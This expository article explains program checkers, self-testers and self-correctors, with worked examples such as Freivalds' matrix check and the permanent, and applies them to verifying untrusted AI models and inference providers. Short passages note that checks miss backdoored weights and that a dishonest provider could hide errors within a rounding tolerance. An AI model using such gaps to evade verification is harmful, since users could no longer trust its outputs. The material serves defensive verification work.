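# Program checking, self-testing and self-correction for verifying the outputs of untrusted models

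## What are program checkers, self-testers and self-correctors?

Program checking, self-testing and self-correction are methods for judging, and sometimes repairing, a computer program's answers by running it on chosen inputs instead of reading its code. Manuel Blum, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues developed them in the late 1980s, mostly for mathematical tasks such as multiplying numbers or matrices. They proved that, for certain functions, a short randomized procedure can catch a wrong answer, or recover the right one, with a chance of failure that the user sets in advance. Since 2024, cryptographers and learning theorists have applied the same tools to machine learning models that may be faulty or sabotaged. The methods suit these models because users can easily run them, even though their inner workings are very hard to read.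 But the methods also require the task to have mathematical structure, as multiplication does, and it is an open question how much of what people ask models to do has such structure.

Suppose you want to compute a target function f using a fast but untrusted program P, which may be wrong on some inputs. You have black-box access to P, meaning you can send it any input x and read the output P(x), but you cannot inspect its code or, if it is a model, its weights. *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error* (Magniez) distinguishes three tools for this situation. A checker decides whether to trust P's answer on one particular input. A self-tester estimates whether P is right on most inputs. A self-corrector uses a P that is right on most inputs to compute f correctly on any input.

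### The checker

Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's original definition. A checker for f is a randomized procedure that receives an input x and a confidence parameter k, and that may call P on x and on other inputs. For every program P that halts on all inputs, it must satisfy two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
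- If P(x) ≠ f(x), the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

With k = 20, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer is below one in a million. This probability comes only from the checker's own coin flips, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary picked x.

The conditions do not cover a program that is right on x but wrong on some other input, so either verdict is acceptable in that case. *Designing Checkers for Programs that Run in Parallel* (Rubinfeld, 1996) states this explicitly, and its checker for the majority function shows why the definition needs this latitude. Majority takes a string of n bits and outputs whether more than half of them are ones, so shuffling the bits cannot change the answer. The checker randomly shuffles x k times, runs P on each shuffled copy, and rejects if any answer differs from P(x). It then runs P on k shuffled strings with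 no ones, k with a single one, and so on up to n ones. The right answers for these strings are known by construction, and the checker rejects if P gets any of them wrong.

To see why this works, suppose x has l ones and P(x) is wrong. If P is right on at least half of all strings with l ones, each shuffle of x has at least a 1/2 chance of exposing a disagreement. If P is wrong on more than half of them, each known string with l ones has at least a 1/2 chance of exposing the error. Either way, the probability that k attempts all miss is at most 1/2^k. A CORRECT verdict is therefore evidence that P(x) is right. A BUGGY verdict means that P is wrong on some input, but P(x) may still be right, because a disagreement between P(x) and P on a shuffled copy shows only that one of the two answers is wrong.

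A trained model will almost certainly be wrong on some input, so the first condition won't apply to it. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee that the checker will accept any of the model's right answers. A particular checker may do better than the definition requires, but someone has to show that separately.

### The self-tester and the self-corrector

The other two definitions use the error rate of P, which is the probability that P(x) ≠ f(x) when x is drawn from a fixed probability distribution D on the inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) sets out the definitions that Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld gave, with a parameter β > 0 for the chance of failure.

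Take two thresholds with 0 ≤ ε1 < ε2 ≤ 1. An (ε1, ε2)-self-tester for f is a randomized procedure that calls P and behaves as follows:

- If the error rate of P is at most ε1, it outputs PASS with probability at least 1 − β.
- If the error rate of P is at least ε2, it outputs FAIL with probability at least 1 − β.

If a program's error rate is between the two thresholds, either output is acceptable. Some gap between the thresholds is unavoidable, because a limited number of trials cannot distinguish error rates that are arbitrarily close together. The gap can be wide, as in the self-tester that Warmbrand presents for multiplication modulo a number R, where ε1 = 1/864 and ε2 = 1/16. That self-tester may give either output for a program that errs on one input in a hundred.

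An ε-self-corrector for f is a randomized procedure C that calls P. If the error rate of P is at most ε, then for every input x, C(x) = f(x) with probability at least 1 − β. The error rate is an average over inputs, but the guarantee holds for each input separately, including those on which P is always wrong. Random self-reduction makes this possible by computing f(x) from the values of f at points that are each random, whatever x is.

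Here, "self-correction" means that an outside procedure calls P on random inputs and combines the outputs, without P revising anything. In writing about language models, the term usually means that a model rereads and revises its own answer.

The tester and the corrector can be used together if ε2 ≤ ε. A program with an error rate of ε2 or more will almost always fail the test, so one that passes is very probably accurate enough for the corrector to use. With Warmbrand's constants for modular multiplication and β = 1/1000, the test takes roughly 29,000 calls to P, but it has to be run only once. After that, each corrected product takes about 330 calls instead of one. Neither the test nor the correction needs more calls for longer numbers.

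Such a pair also yields a checker. The checker runs the self-tester on P and outputs BUGGY if P fails. Otherwise it runs the self-corrector on x and compares the result with P(x), outputting CORRECT if they agree and BUGGY if they differ. If P(x) is wrong, then either P's error rate is high and P very probably fails the self-test, or the error rate is low and the self-corrector very probably produces the true f(x), which differs from P(x). A checker does not in turn yield such a pair, because it doesn't provide a correct answer when it outputs BUGGY.

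The choice of D matters more than the definitions may suggest. In the arithmetic examples, D is uniform, so every number in a range is equally likely. A program could be correct on every input its users send and still fail a self-tester, if those inputs are a small part of the range. The opposite case is the dangerous one for models, which can be accurate on average and still err on exactly the inputs an attacker cares about. A self-tester alone doesn't protect against those errors, but a self-corrector does, if one exists for f.

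### Why the tool must differ from the program

As Kompella and Adleman point out, every computable function has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program for f and compares its answer with P's. But if we knew that program was correct, we would not need P, and otherwise we have two untrusted programs. Warmbrand objects that if a mistake is natural enough for one programmer to make in P, whoever writes the second program will probably make it too, and both programs will then give the same wrong answer. Running P again on the same input may expose a temporary hardware fault, but it will reproduce any software fault.

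Blum's remedy was to limit the tool's running time. Let T be the time that the fastest correct program for f needs. The tool's own running time, excluding the time P spends answering its calls, must be o(T), meaning its ratio to T shrinks towards zero as the inputs grow. A tool within this limit cannot contain a method for computing f, because that method would be a correct program faster than the fastest one. It has to get its values of f from P and check whether they are consistent with each other, so a mistake in the usual way of computing f cannot occur in both P and the tool. Warmbrand adds that, for efficiency, the total time, including calls, should stay within a constant factor of P's own.

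For many functions nobody knows T, so the best available comparison is with the fastest known algorithm. Kompella and Adleman's example is modular exponentiation, computing a^b mod m, which RSA encryption uses. The fastest method they knew of takes a number of multiplications proportional to log b. Their checker makes on the order of log log b calls to P and does on the order of log log b + log log m multiplications itself. For a 2,048-bit exponent, log b is about 2,048 and log log b is about 11.

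That comparison makes the checker look more efficient than it is, because the rule concerns growth rates and ignores constant factors. With k = 10 and the number of repetitions that Kompella and Adleman specify, the first testing stage alone takes nearly ten thousand multiplications at this size, while computing the answer directly takes about three thousand. So the checker is different from the program in the sense that the rule requires, but anyone who could do the exponentiation themselves would do less work that way than by running the checker.

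Running time is also not the only resource that can be counted. Reading n bits takes n steps, which is as long as an ordinary majority program needs, so no checker that reads its whole input could satisfy the rule. Rubinfeld counts parallel steps instead. Any program that computes majority on a polynomial number of processors needs on the order of log n / log log n steps, while her checker needs on the order of log* n steps, and log* n is at most 5 for any n up to 2^65,536.

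The rule is an imperfect stand-in for independence. It excludes a slow method even if that method shares nothing with P, and it does not stop the tool's author from misreading the definition of f in the same way as the author of P did. The tool can also have its own bugs. Rubinfeld addresses this by observing, without proof, that most of the checkers found so far that meet the rule also seem to be simpler than any program for the function, and simpler code is less likely to be wrong.

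### A program without memory

In all these definitions P is a fixed function, so its output on an input y is the same on every call, regardless of earlier inputs. The proofs depend on this. For example, the argument for the majority checker begins by counting the strings on which P is wrong, and that count is not defined if P's answers can change between calls. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) treats programs that adapt to earlier calls as a separate problem. A chatbot whose input includes the previous turns of a conversation is outside the basic definitions, unless its user starts a new conversation for every call and fixes the model's random choices.

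### Proofs, tests and checks

Programmers already had two ways of gaining confidence in software. One is to prove the program correct. A proof covers every input in advance, which no checker does, but it requires the code, and Warmbrand notes that the proof is nearly always far more complex than the program. It also applies only to the program as written, so the compiler or the hardware may still introduce errors. A checker examines the actual output, so it covers the software, the operating system and the machine together, as Kompella and Adleman stress. A checker also depends only on the function f, so it still works when a faster program for f replaces the old one, although the old proof no longer applies. The same would be true when a new version of a model replaces an old one.

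The other way is ordinary testing, in which a programmer runs P on sample inputs and compares the outputs with answers known to be right. Those answers often come from a second program, which has the weakness already described. Even if P does well on the samples, it may be wrong on the input the user cares about. Goldwasser, Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues (2008), in *A (de)constructive approach to program checking*, describe the newer approach, program checking, as considering correctness input by input instead of verifying the full program. This takes extra computation, because a checker has to run every time P does, while a proof only has to be done once.

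### Early history

Random self-reduction is older than program checking. In the early 1980s the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali used it in their work on encryption. They studied the problem of telling whether a number is a square modulo a product of two large primes, and showed that a method which succeeds on most random instances can be turned into one that succeeds on all of them. This is evidence of security, because if the problem is hard on some instances, it is hard on nearly all of them, so a random key is safe. Blum and his colleagues used the same implication to turn a program that is right on nearly all inputs into one that is right on all of them.

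Blum and Sampath Kannan presented program checkers in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* at a 1989 conference. In 1990, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld presented self-testing/correcting pairs for numerical problems, including integer multiplication and matrix multiplication over a finite field. Richard Lipton's *New Directions in Testing* (1991) contains a self-corrector for any function that can be written as a low-degree polynomial, as described in Trevisan's *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* (2004). One such function is the permanent of a matrix, which is related to the determinant, but nobody knows a fast algorithm for computing the permanent.

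Trevisan summarizes the procedure common to this work as running the self-tester first, discarding the program if the tester rejects it, and otherwise using the program only through the self-corrector. He also describes how self-testers became a central ingredient of probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can check by reading only a few randomly chosen places. From the late 1990s, it became common to see self-correctors as decoders for error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message to protect it against noise. In this view, the full table of P's answers is a damaged copy of the table of f, and a self-corrector restores one entry by reading a few others.

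## How can an answer be checked for less work than finding it?

Checking an answer can take less work than computing it when a right answer has to satisfy a relation that a wrong answer will probably break. For a matrix product, the relation is an algebraic identity, and testing it takes far fewer multiplications than computing the product. For graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same shape, the checker runs the program again on inputs derived from the originals, and a wrong answer very probably leads to a contradiction.

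### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Suppose an untrusted program receives two n-by-n matrices A and B and returns a matrix C, which should be their product AB. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a way to check C in the late 1970s, about a decade before Blum defined checkers:

1. Pick a random vector r with n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Br, and multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
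3. Compute Cr, and accept C if it equals A(Br).

A correct C always passes, because (AB)r = A(Br) for every r. The check only multiplies matrices by vectors. Each of these products takes n² multiplications, while computing AB by the schoolbook method takes n³.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns 51 instead of 50 in the last place. There are four possible vectors r:

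| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

The error is in the second column of C, so the check catches it exactly when the second entry of r is 1, which happens half the time.

A wrong C of any size passes with probability at most 1/2. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the check to a product supplied by a language model, gives a short argument. Let D = AB − C. The two sides of the check differ by Dr, so C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry D_jk. Entry j of Dr is the sum D_j1·r_1 + … + D_jn·r_n. With the other entries of r fixed, changing r_k from 0 to 1 changes this sum by D_jk, which is not zero, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the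 two values. Since r_k is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the sum is zero with probability at most 1/2, whatever the other entries are.

The program must commit to C before the user draws r. If it had access to r first, it could return a wrong C whose errors cancel when C is multiplied by that vector.

Each further round with a new random vector r at least halves the chance of missing an error. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook product takes a trillion multiplications. One round of the check takes three matrix-vector products of 100 million multiplications each, so twenty rounds take about 6 billion. A wrong product passes all twenty with probability at most about one in a million.

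When the matrix entries come from a large finite field, such as the integers modulo a large prime, one round can be enough. The user draws each entry of r from the whole field instead of from 0 and 1. By the same argument, at most one value of r_k makes the sum zero, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/q, where q is the number of elements in the field. With q above a million, one round is as reliable as twenty rounds with 0/1 vectors.

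Freivalds' check also does more than Blum's definition requires. It uses only A, B and C and makes no further calls to the program, so it accepts every correct product, however often the program is wrong on other inputs. For the same reason, the check works whether or not the program has memory.

### Cheaper than any possible program

Blum's rule compares the tool with the fastest correct program, not with the schoolbook method. For matrix multiplication, nobody could make that comparison until November 2026. It depends on the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, which is the smallest power for which two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is below 2.81, and by 2026 researchers had reduced the bound to 2.371177, as *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) recounts.

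Lower bounds improved much more slowly. Any method has to produce n² outputs, so ω is at least 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that the best lower bounds were constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n². These bounds did not rule out a program that multiplies matrices in time proportional to n². An n² check would be faster than such a program by at most a constant factor, which is not enough for Blum's rule.

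In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a version that holds over every field, and Rafael Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* gave an explicit algorithm. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof of the matching lower bound, so ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. The proof is by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeated compression would make the network smaller than a separate theorem allows.

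The ratio of n² to n^(9/4) is 1/n^(1/4), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Freivalds' check therefore takes less work than any program for matrix multiplication, in the sense that Blum's rule requires, if we count arithmetic operations. The computer-checked version of the theorem, written for the proof checker Lean, defines a program as a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications on the matrix entries and constants. Each operation counts as one unit of work, and the outputs must equal the product exactly. This model excludes methods that manipulate the individual bits of the entries and methods that return only an approximate product. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, rebuilt the proof and ran it successfully through two separate checking programs.

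The new theorem makes little practical difference at the sizes people use, because n^(1/4) grows very slowly. OpenAI's paper also shows that, for each fixed size, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. The Lean version leaves out this bound. For n = 10,000 the bound is 500 million, which is less than the 6 billion multiplications of the twenty-round check, so it doesn't prove that twenty rounds take less work than every possible multiplication program. It does prove this for a single round over a large field, which takes 300 million multiplications, as it does at every size above n = 1,296. The check saves much more work when compared with the programs people actually run, and Maier expects the result to leave practical computing unchanged.

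*A (de)constructive approach to program checking* had earlier proved that checking can take less circuit depth than computing. Circuit depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each has to wait for the one before. The paper's matrix multiplication checker has constant depth, which is provably less than any program for the product can achieve. Previous checkers needed nearly logarithmic depth. In 2026, the advantage was proved for the total number of operations too.

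### The graph isomorphism checker

Freivalds' check relies on an identity that every correct matrix product satisfies. A yes-or-no answer gives a checker much less information to test. In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) showed how to check such answers for graph isomorphism by calling the program on related inputs.

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Two graphs G and H are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of G can turn it into H. The untrusted program P receives G and H and outputs only "yes" or "no". The checker handles each answer differently.

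If P outputs "yes", the checker uses P to build the relabelling one vertex at a time. It marks the first vertex of G by attaching a cluster of new vertices, all joined to each other and too numerous to be confused with any part of the original graph. It then tries the vertices of H one at a time, attaching an identical cluster to the candidate and calling P on the two marked graphs. When P outputs "yes", the checker pairs the two marked vertices, leaves their clusters in place, and moves on to the next vertex of G with a cluster of a different size. If P outputs "no" for every candidate in H, these answers contradict its earlier "yes", and the checker outputs BUGGY.

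Once every vertex has a partner, the checker confirms, for every pair of vertices, that the two are joined in G exactly when their partners are joined in H. For graphs with 100 vertices, building the pairing takes at most 5,050 calls to P, and checking it takes at most 4,950 comparisons. A false "yes" can never pass, because no valid relabelling exists. If P is right on every input, the construction always succeeds. The finished relabelling is a certificate, meaning extra output that lets a simple procedure confirm an answer. Programs for the greatest common divisor can also supply one.

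If P outputs "no", there is no relabelling to inspect. The checker instead repeats the following test k times:

1. Flip a fair coin to choose G or H.
2. Relabel the vertices of the chosen graph at random to get a scrambled copy K.
3. Call P on G and K. The right output is "yes" if the coin chose G and "no" if it chose H. If P outputs anything else, stop and output BUGGY.

If all k rounds succeed, the checker outputs CORRECT. When G and H are not isomorphic, a program that is right on every input passes every round, because K is isomorphic to G only when the coin flip selected G.

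Now suppose the "no" was false, so G and H have the same shape. Then random relabellings of G and H have the same probability distribution. For example, suppose each graph is three vertices in a line, with vertex 1 in the middle in G and vertex 2 in the middle in H. A random relabelling of either graph puts each vertex in the middle with probability 1/3, so if K has vertex 3 in the middle, it is equally likely to have come from G or H. P's input therefore contains no information about the coin, and P's output matches the coin with probability 1/2. The coin flips are independent, so a false "no" passes all k rounds with probability 2^−k.

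This argument doesn't assume that P always gives the same output for the same input. Even a program that remembered every earlier call could do no better than guess the next coin flip. Memory wouldn't help it pass off a false "yes" either, because the checker inspects the relabelling itself. So the checker would catch a false answer just as reliably from a chatbot that keeps a record of the conversation, as long as the chatbot can't see the coin flips.

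As Blum's definition allows, this checker can reject right answers. A model that correctly outputs "no" for G and H but errs on 5% of the scrambled pairs will pass all twenty rounds only about 36% of the time. A correct "yes" can also be rejected, because one wrong "no" during the construction can stop the checker from finding the true relabelling. Freivalds' check avoids this problem because it doesn't call the program again. Still, testing an answer through further calls later led to checkers for whole complexity classes, including many problems that have no identity as convenient as (AB)r = A(Br).

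### Checking a neural network on someone else's hardware

Matrix checks are useful for AI models because most of the work of running a neural network is multiplying matrices of weights by data. Many users cannot run a large model on their own machines, even when its weights are public, so they pay a provider to run it. The provider might run a smaller model to save money, or its hardware might be faulty. A user who has the weights can check the provider's matrix products without redoing the multiplications.

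Freivalds' check adds very little computing time for large square matrices. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that, for n = 32,768 in 32-bit arithmetic, ten rounds took 0.48% as long as the multiplication itself on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and 0.59% as long on AMD's MI300X. Ten rounds need only about 0.09% as many operations as the multiplication, but chips multiply a matrix by a few vectors less efficiently than they multiply two large matrices. The overhead was this low only because the ten vectors were processed together. A version that processed them one at a time added 200% to 2,900% for small matrices and 3% to 12% for n = 16,384 and above. The overhead is also higher in the 16-bit format common in AI training, because special circuits speed up the large multiplication more than the check.

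Text generation is harder to check. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each step multiplies a weight matrix M by a single vector x. To check a claimed result y = Mx, Freivalds' method would combine the rows of M with random weights r, giving the row vector rᵀM, and compare (rᵀM)x with rᵀy. But computing rᵀM takes as much work as computing Mx, so the user saves no work. The user could instead compute rᵀM once, keep r secret and reuse both for every x. Slalom, an earlier system, did this, but Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that the secret leaks over repeated queries.

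Merbaum and colleagues found a way to use fresh random choices every time with little computation. They start with a random vector e that has only a small number t of nonzero entries, so the user combines only t rows of M. On its own, this is a poor test. If M has 16,384 rows, t is 204 and one entry of y is wrong, the check catches the error only when e is nonzero in that position, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

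An error-correcting code removes this weakness. It uses a fixed public matrix G to turn y into a longer vector Gᵀy, and the encodings of any two different vectors differ in at least a fraction δ of their positions. One wrong entry in y therefore produces errors in many positions of Gᵀy, and a few random probes will probably hit one. The user also needs the encoded weight matrix Q = GᵀM, which takes a lot of computation but doesn't depend on x, so someone can compute it once and publish it. Anyone can verify Q because G and M are public. The user then draws a fresh e and tests whether (eᵀQ)x = eᵀ(Gᵀy).

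A wrong y passes one such test with probability at most (1 − δ)^t + 1/(q − 1), where q is the size of the field. Maverick uses 31-bit numbers, so the second term is about one in two billion. If δ = 1/10 and t = 204, the total is about one in a billion. The bound holds however much computing power the provider has, because it depends only on the user's random choices.

The server multiplies each matrix and vector once, as it would anyway, so verification adds almost nothing to its work. The user's machine checks these products and performs the other steps, such as attention and activation functions, itself. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the user's work, including hiding x from the server, took 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135.12 milliseconds for computing the product locally. For whole models, Merbaum and colleagues report that a laptop and a desktop generated text 81 to 270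 times faster with Maverick than by running Qwen3-32B themselves. This comparison favors Maverick because the model doesn't fit in either machine's memory. Still, the laptop could generate 7 to 15 tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, which it cannot run at all on its own. The main drawback is storage, since the user has to keep the encoded matrices.

The user must also have access to the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) explains that a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that ties a provider to one set of weights, isn't enough by itself, because nobody can compute the combined rows from it. For a secret model, the provider needs a method that takes more computation, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret data. Merbaum and colleagues cite FlashProve, a system of this kind from the AI company Anthropic,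 which takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove a single token from Llama 4 and about 21 seconds to verify the proof.

Freivalds' check requires exact equality, but neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, and two machines can round the same calculation differently even when both run it correctly. Maverick converts weights and inputs to integers, so it verifies a slightly rounded version of the published network. The conversion changed perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by at most 0.2%. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) keeps floating-point numbers for part of the calculation and accepts small differences, up to a tolerance based on measurements of honest runs. A dishonest provider could therefore introduce errors within that tolerance without being caught.

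In all these systems, the target function f is the network's calculation. A passed check is strong evidence that the provider ran the stated network on the user's input, but it is not evidence that the network's answer is true. If the network gives the wrong date for a battle, an honest server will return it and every matrix product will pass. The check will also miss a backdoor in the weights, because a server that faithfully runs the sabotaged network computes f correctly. To check the date itself, f would have to be the function that maps questions to true answers, and nobody has an identity like (AB)r = A(Br) for that function.

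## How can a mostly correct program be made correct on every input?

A self-corrector recovers f(x) from P's outputs on other, random inputs by using an identity that f satisfies. The examples below assume that P has passed a self-test, so its error rate is low.

### Correcting a multiplication program

Let f(x, y) = xy mod R, the remainder after dividing xy by R. With R = 100, this is the last two digits of xy, and there are 10,000 possible input pairs. Suppose a user wants f(37, 58). The full product is 2,146, so the right answer is 46, but P always returns 47 for this pair, so calling it again won't help.

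The corrector that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld designed works as follows, slightly simplified:

1. Pick x1 at random from 0 to 99 and let x2 = x − x1 mod 100. Split y into y1 and y2 in the same way, with a separate random number.
2. Call P on (x1, y1), (x1, y2), (x2, y1) and (x2, y2).
3. Add the four outputs mod 100.
4. Repeat with fresh random splits, and return the most common sum.

If all four outputs are right, so is the sum, because (x1 + x2)(y1 + y2) = x1y1 + x1y2 + x2y1 + x2y2. For example, if the random draws are x1 = 81 and y1 = 12, then x2 = 56 and y2 = 46:

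| Call to P | Full product | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|
| 81 × 12 | 972 | 72 |
| 81 × 46 | 3,726 | 26 |
| 56 × 12 | 672 | 72 |
| 56 × 46 | 2,576 | 76 |

The last column adds up to 246, which gives the right answer, 46. P's permanent mistake on (37, 58) matters only if that pair is among the four, which has a 1 in 2,500 chance of happening in each round.

P may also be wrong on many other pairs. Each value of x2 comes from exactly one value of x1, so x2 is as random as x1, and the same holds for y1 and y2. Each of the four pairs is therefore equally likely to be any of the 10,000. If P is wrong on at most 1/16 of all pairs (625), each call has at most a 1/16 chance of returning a wrong output. The chance that at least one of the four outputs is wrong is at most the sum of these chances, 1/4. This rule, the union bound, holds even though the four pairs are not independent.

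The corrector has to split both numbers. Suppose P is wrong whenever y = 58, which is an error rate of 1%. If the corrector split x and left y alone, both of its calls to P would have y = 58 and return wrong outputs in every round. When it splits both numbers, a round can fail only if y1 or y2 is 58, which has a 2% chance.

Repetition reduces the remaining risk. Warmbrand gives the number of rounds as 12 ln(1/β), where β is the acceptable chance of failure. For β = one in a million, that is 166 rounds and 664 calls. On average at least 124 of the 166 sums are right, and the corrector can return a wrong answer only if 83 or fewer are. Fewer rounds would also work, since Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on deviations from an average, shows that 8 ln(1/β) are enough, or 111 in this case. The error rate could also be higher than 1/16. Any rate below 1/8 makes each round right more than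 half the time, so the majority will still be right after enough rounds.

The corrector itself only adds, subtracts and compares numbers. It can make all 664 calls at once, because no call depends on another's output.

For ordinary multiplication, without a modulus, of numbers below 2^n, the corrector splits x modulo 2^n, so x1 + x2 may equal x + 2^n instead of x. When it detects this, it subtracts the extra terms from the sum of the products. These terms are multiples of powers of two, so a computer can calculate them by shifting binary digits.

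### The general recipe

The same procedure works for any function with a random self-reduction. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, give a formal definition. A nonadaptive random self-reduction uses x and a string r of random bits to choose c inputs, all before it sees any value of f. It must satisfy two conditions:

- For every x and at least 3/4 of the strings r, it computes f(x) correctly from x, r and the values of f at the c chosen inputs.
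- For any two inputs x and x′ of the same length, the i-th chosen input has the same probability distribution whether the reduction started from x or from x′.

The second condition applies to each chosen input separately. Together the inputs may depend heavily on x, as x1 and x2 do, since they always add up to x.

In this section's examples, the computation is right for every r, so a round fails only if P gives a wrong output. An error rate of at most 1/(4c) therefore makes each round right with probability at least 3/4. Modular multiplication has c = 4, which gives the 1/16. Finding the remainder x mod R takes only two calls, on random numbers that add up to x, so its corrector works up to an error rate of 1/8. Multiplying a vector x by a fixed matrix M also takes two calls, because Mx = Mr + M(x − r) for any vector r. Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu (2026) note in *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction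 for Linear Problems* that repeating this and taking the majority answer works whenever P is right on more than 3/4 of inputs.

A corrector may need more calls to P if P accepts only certain inputs. If the entries of x are all 0 or 1, x − r will usually contain other numbers, and P may not accept it. In *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube*, Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2024) studied correctors that may call P only on strings of 0s and 1s. These use roughly log n calls for strings of length n, instead of two, and no such corrector can do much better.

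### Polynomials and random lines

Many functions don't split into sums as neatly as multiplication does, but a more general identity applies to every low-degree polynomial over a finite field. A polynomial's degree d is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats, so x1²x2 has degree 3.

Suppose f is such a polynomial and x is a point, meaning one value for each variable. The corrector picks a random point b and considers the line of points x + tb, where t runs through the field. Along this line, f becomes a polynomial g(t) = f(x + tb) in the single variable t, still of degree at most d. The value the user wants is g(0). A polynomial of degree d in one variable is determined by its values at any d + 1 places, so the corrector proceeds as follows:

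1. Call P on the points x + tb for t = 1, 2, …, d + 1.
2. Find the polynomial of degree at most d that passes through the d + 1 outputs. This is called interpolation.
3. Evaluate that polynomial at t = 0.

Each point x + tb with t ≠ 0 is uniformly random on its own. For any point z, exactly one value of b makes x + tb equal to z, which is b = (z − x)/t. Since every b is equally likely, so is every z. At t = 0 the point is always x, and the corrector never calls P there.

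If P has error rate δ, the probability that at least one of the d + 1 outputs is wrong is at most (d + 1)δ, by the union bound (Sudan, Redlich and Saraf, 2007, *Lecture 16*). When δ is at most 1/(3(d + 1)), a line fails with probability at most 1/3, so the corrector can repeat the procedure on new lines and take the most common result.

### The permanent

The permanent of an n-by-n matrix is the sum of all products of n entries, with one entry from each row and one from each column. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Every product has n factors, so the permanent is a polynomial of degree n in the n² entries of the matrix.

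Let M have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), with arithmetic modulo 11. Its permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10. Suppose P is always wrong on M. The corrector draws a random matrix X, say with rows (5, 1) and (2, 7), and calls P on three other matrices:

| t | Rows of M + tX, modulo 11 | Permanent, modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 3) and (5, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 4) and (7, 7) | 6 |
| 3 | (5, 5) and (9, 3) | 5 |

For any polynomial g of degree 2, g(0) = 3g(1) − 3g(2) + g(3). This gives 12 − 18 + 5 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11, the permanent of M.

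Lipton proved the general result. *Locally Random Reductions* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1997) states it for a field with more than n + 1 elements and a program P that is right on more than a fraction 1 − 1/(3(n + 1)) of all n-by-n matrices. A fast randomized procedure that calls P can then compute the permanent of every matrix, with a chance of error below 2^−n. For n = 20, P can be wrong on just under 1.6% of matrices. Each line takes 21 calls, and about 250 lines reduce the chance of failure to one in a million, so the procedure makes around 5,200 calls in total.

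The corrector only has to work out the polynomial along a line, where a polynomial of degree 20 has 21 coefficients. Writing out a general polynomial of that degree in 400 variables would take more than 10^33. If no fast algorithm computes the permanent of every matrix, then every fast program must be wrong on a noticeable share of random matrices, by the same reasoning that Goldwasser and Micali applied to squares.

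As with self-testing, it isn't enough for P to be right on the inputs its users send. For example, someone might count the ways to pair workers with jobs by taking the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones that records who can do which job. The corrector would call P on matrices with arbitrary elements of the field in place of those zeros and ones.

### Tolerating more errors

Three calls can interpolate a quadratic, but a single wrong output will spoil the result. Extra calls let the corrector recover the right polynomial even when some outputs are wrong. If at most k outputs are wrong, the corrector can call P at d + 1 + 2k points on the line and look for a polynomial of degree at most d that matches at least d + 1 + k of the outputs. The right polynomial matches that many because at most k outputs are wrong. Any polynomial that matches that many must agree with at least d + 1 correct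 outputs, and d + 1 values determine the polynomial, so it must be the right one. In an example from the EECS 70 course notes, 11 points are enough to recover a polynomial of degree 6 when two values are wrong.

An algorithm by Elwyn Berlekamp and Lloyd Welch finds g without trying every subset of the outputs, which would be slow. It introduces a second unknown polynomial E(t), which is zero wherever the output is wrong. At every queried t, P's output v satisfies g(t)E(t) = vE(t), because either v = g(t) or E(t) = 0. These equations are linear in the coefficients of E and of the product gE, so the corrector can solve for both with ordinary algebra and divide gE by E to get g.

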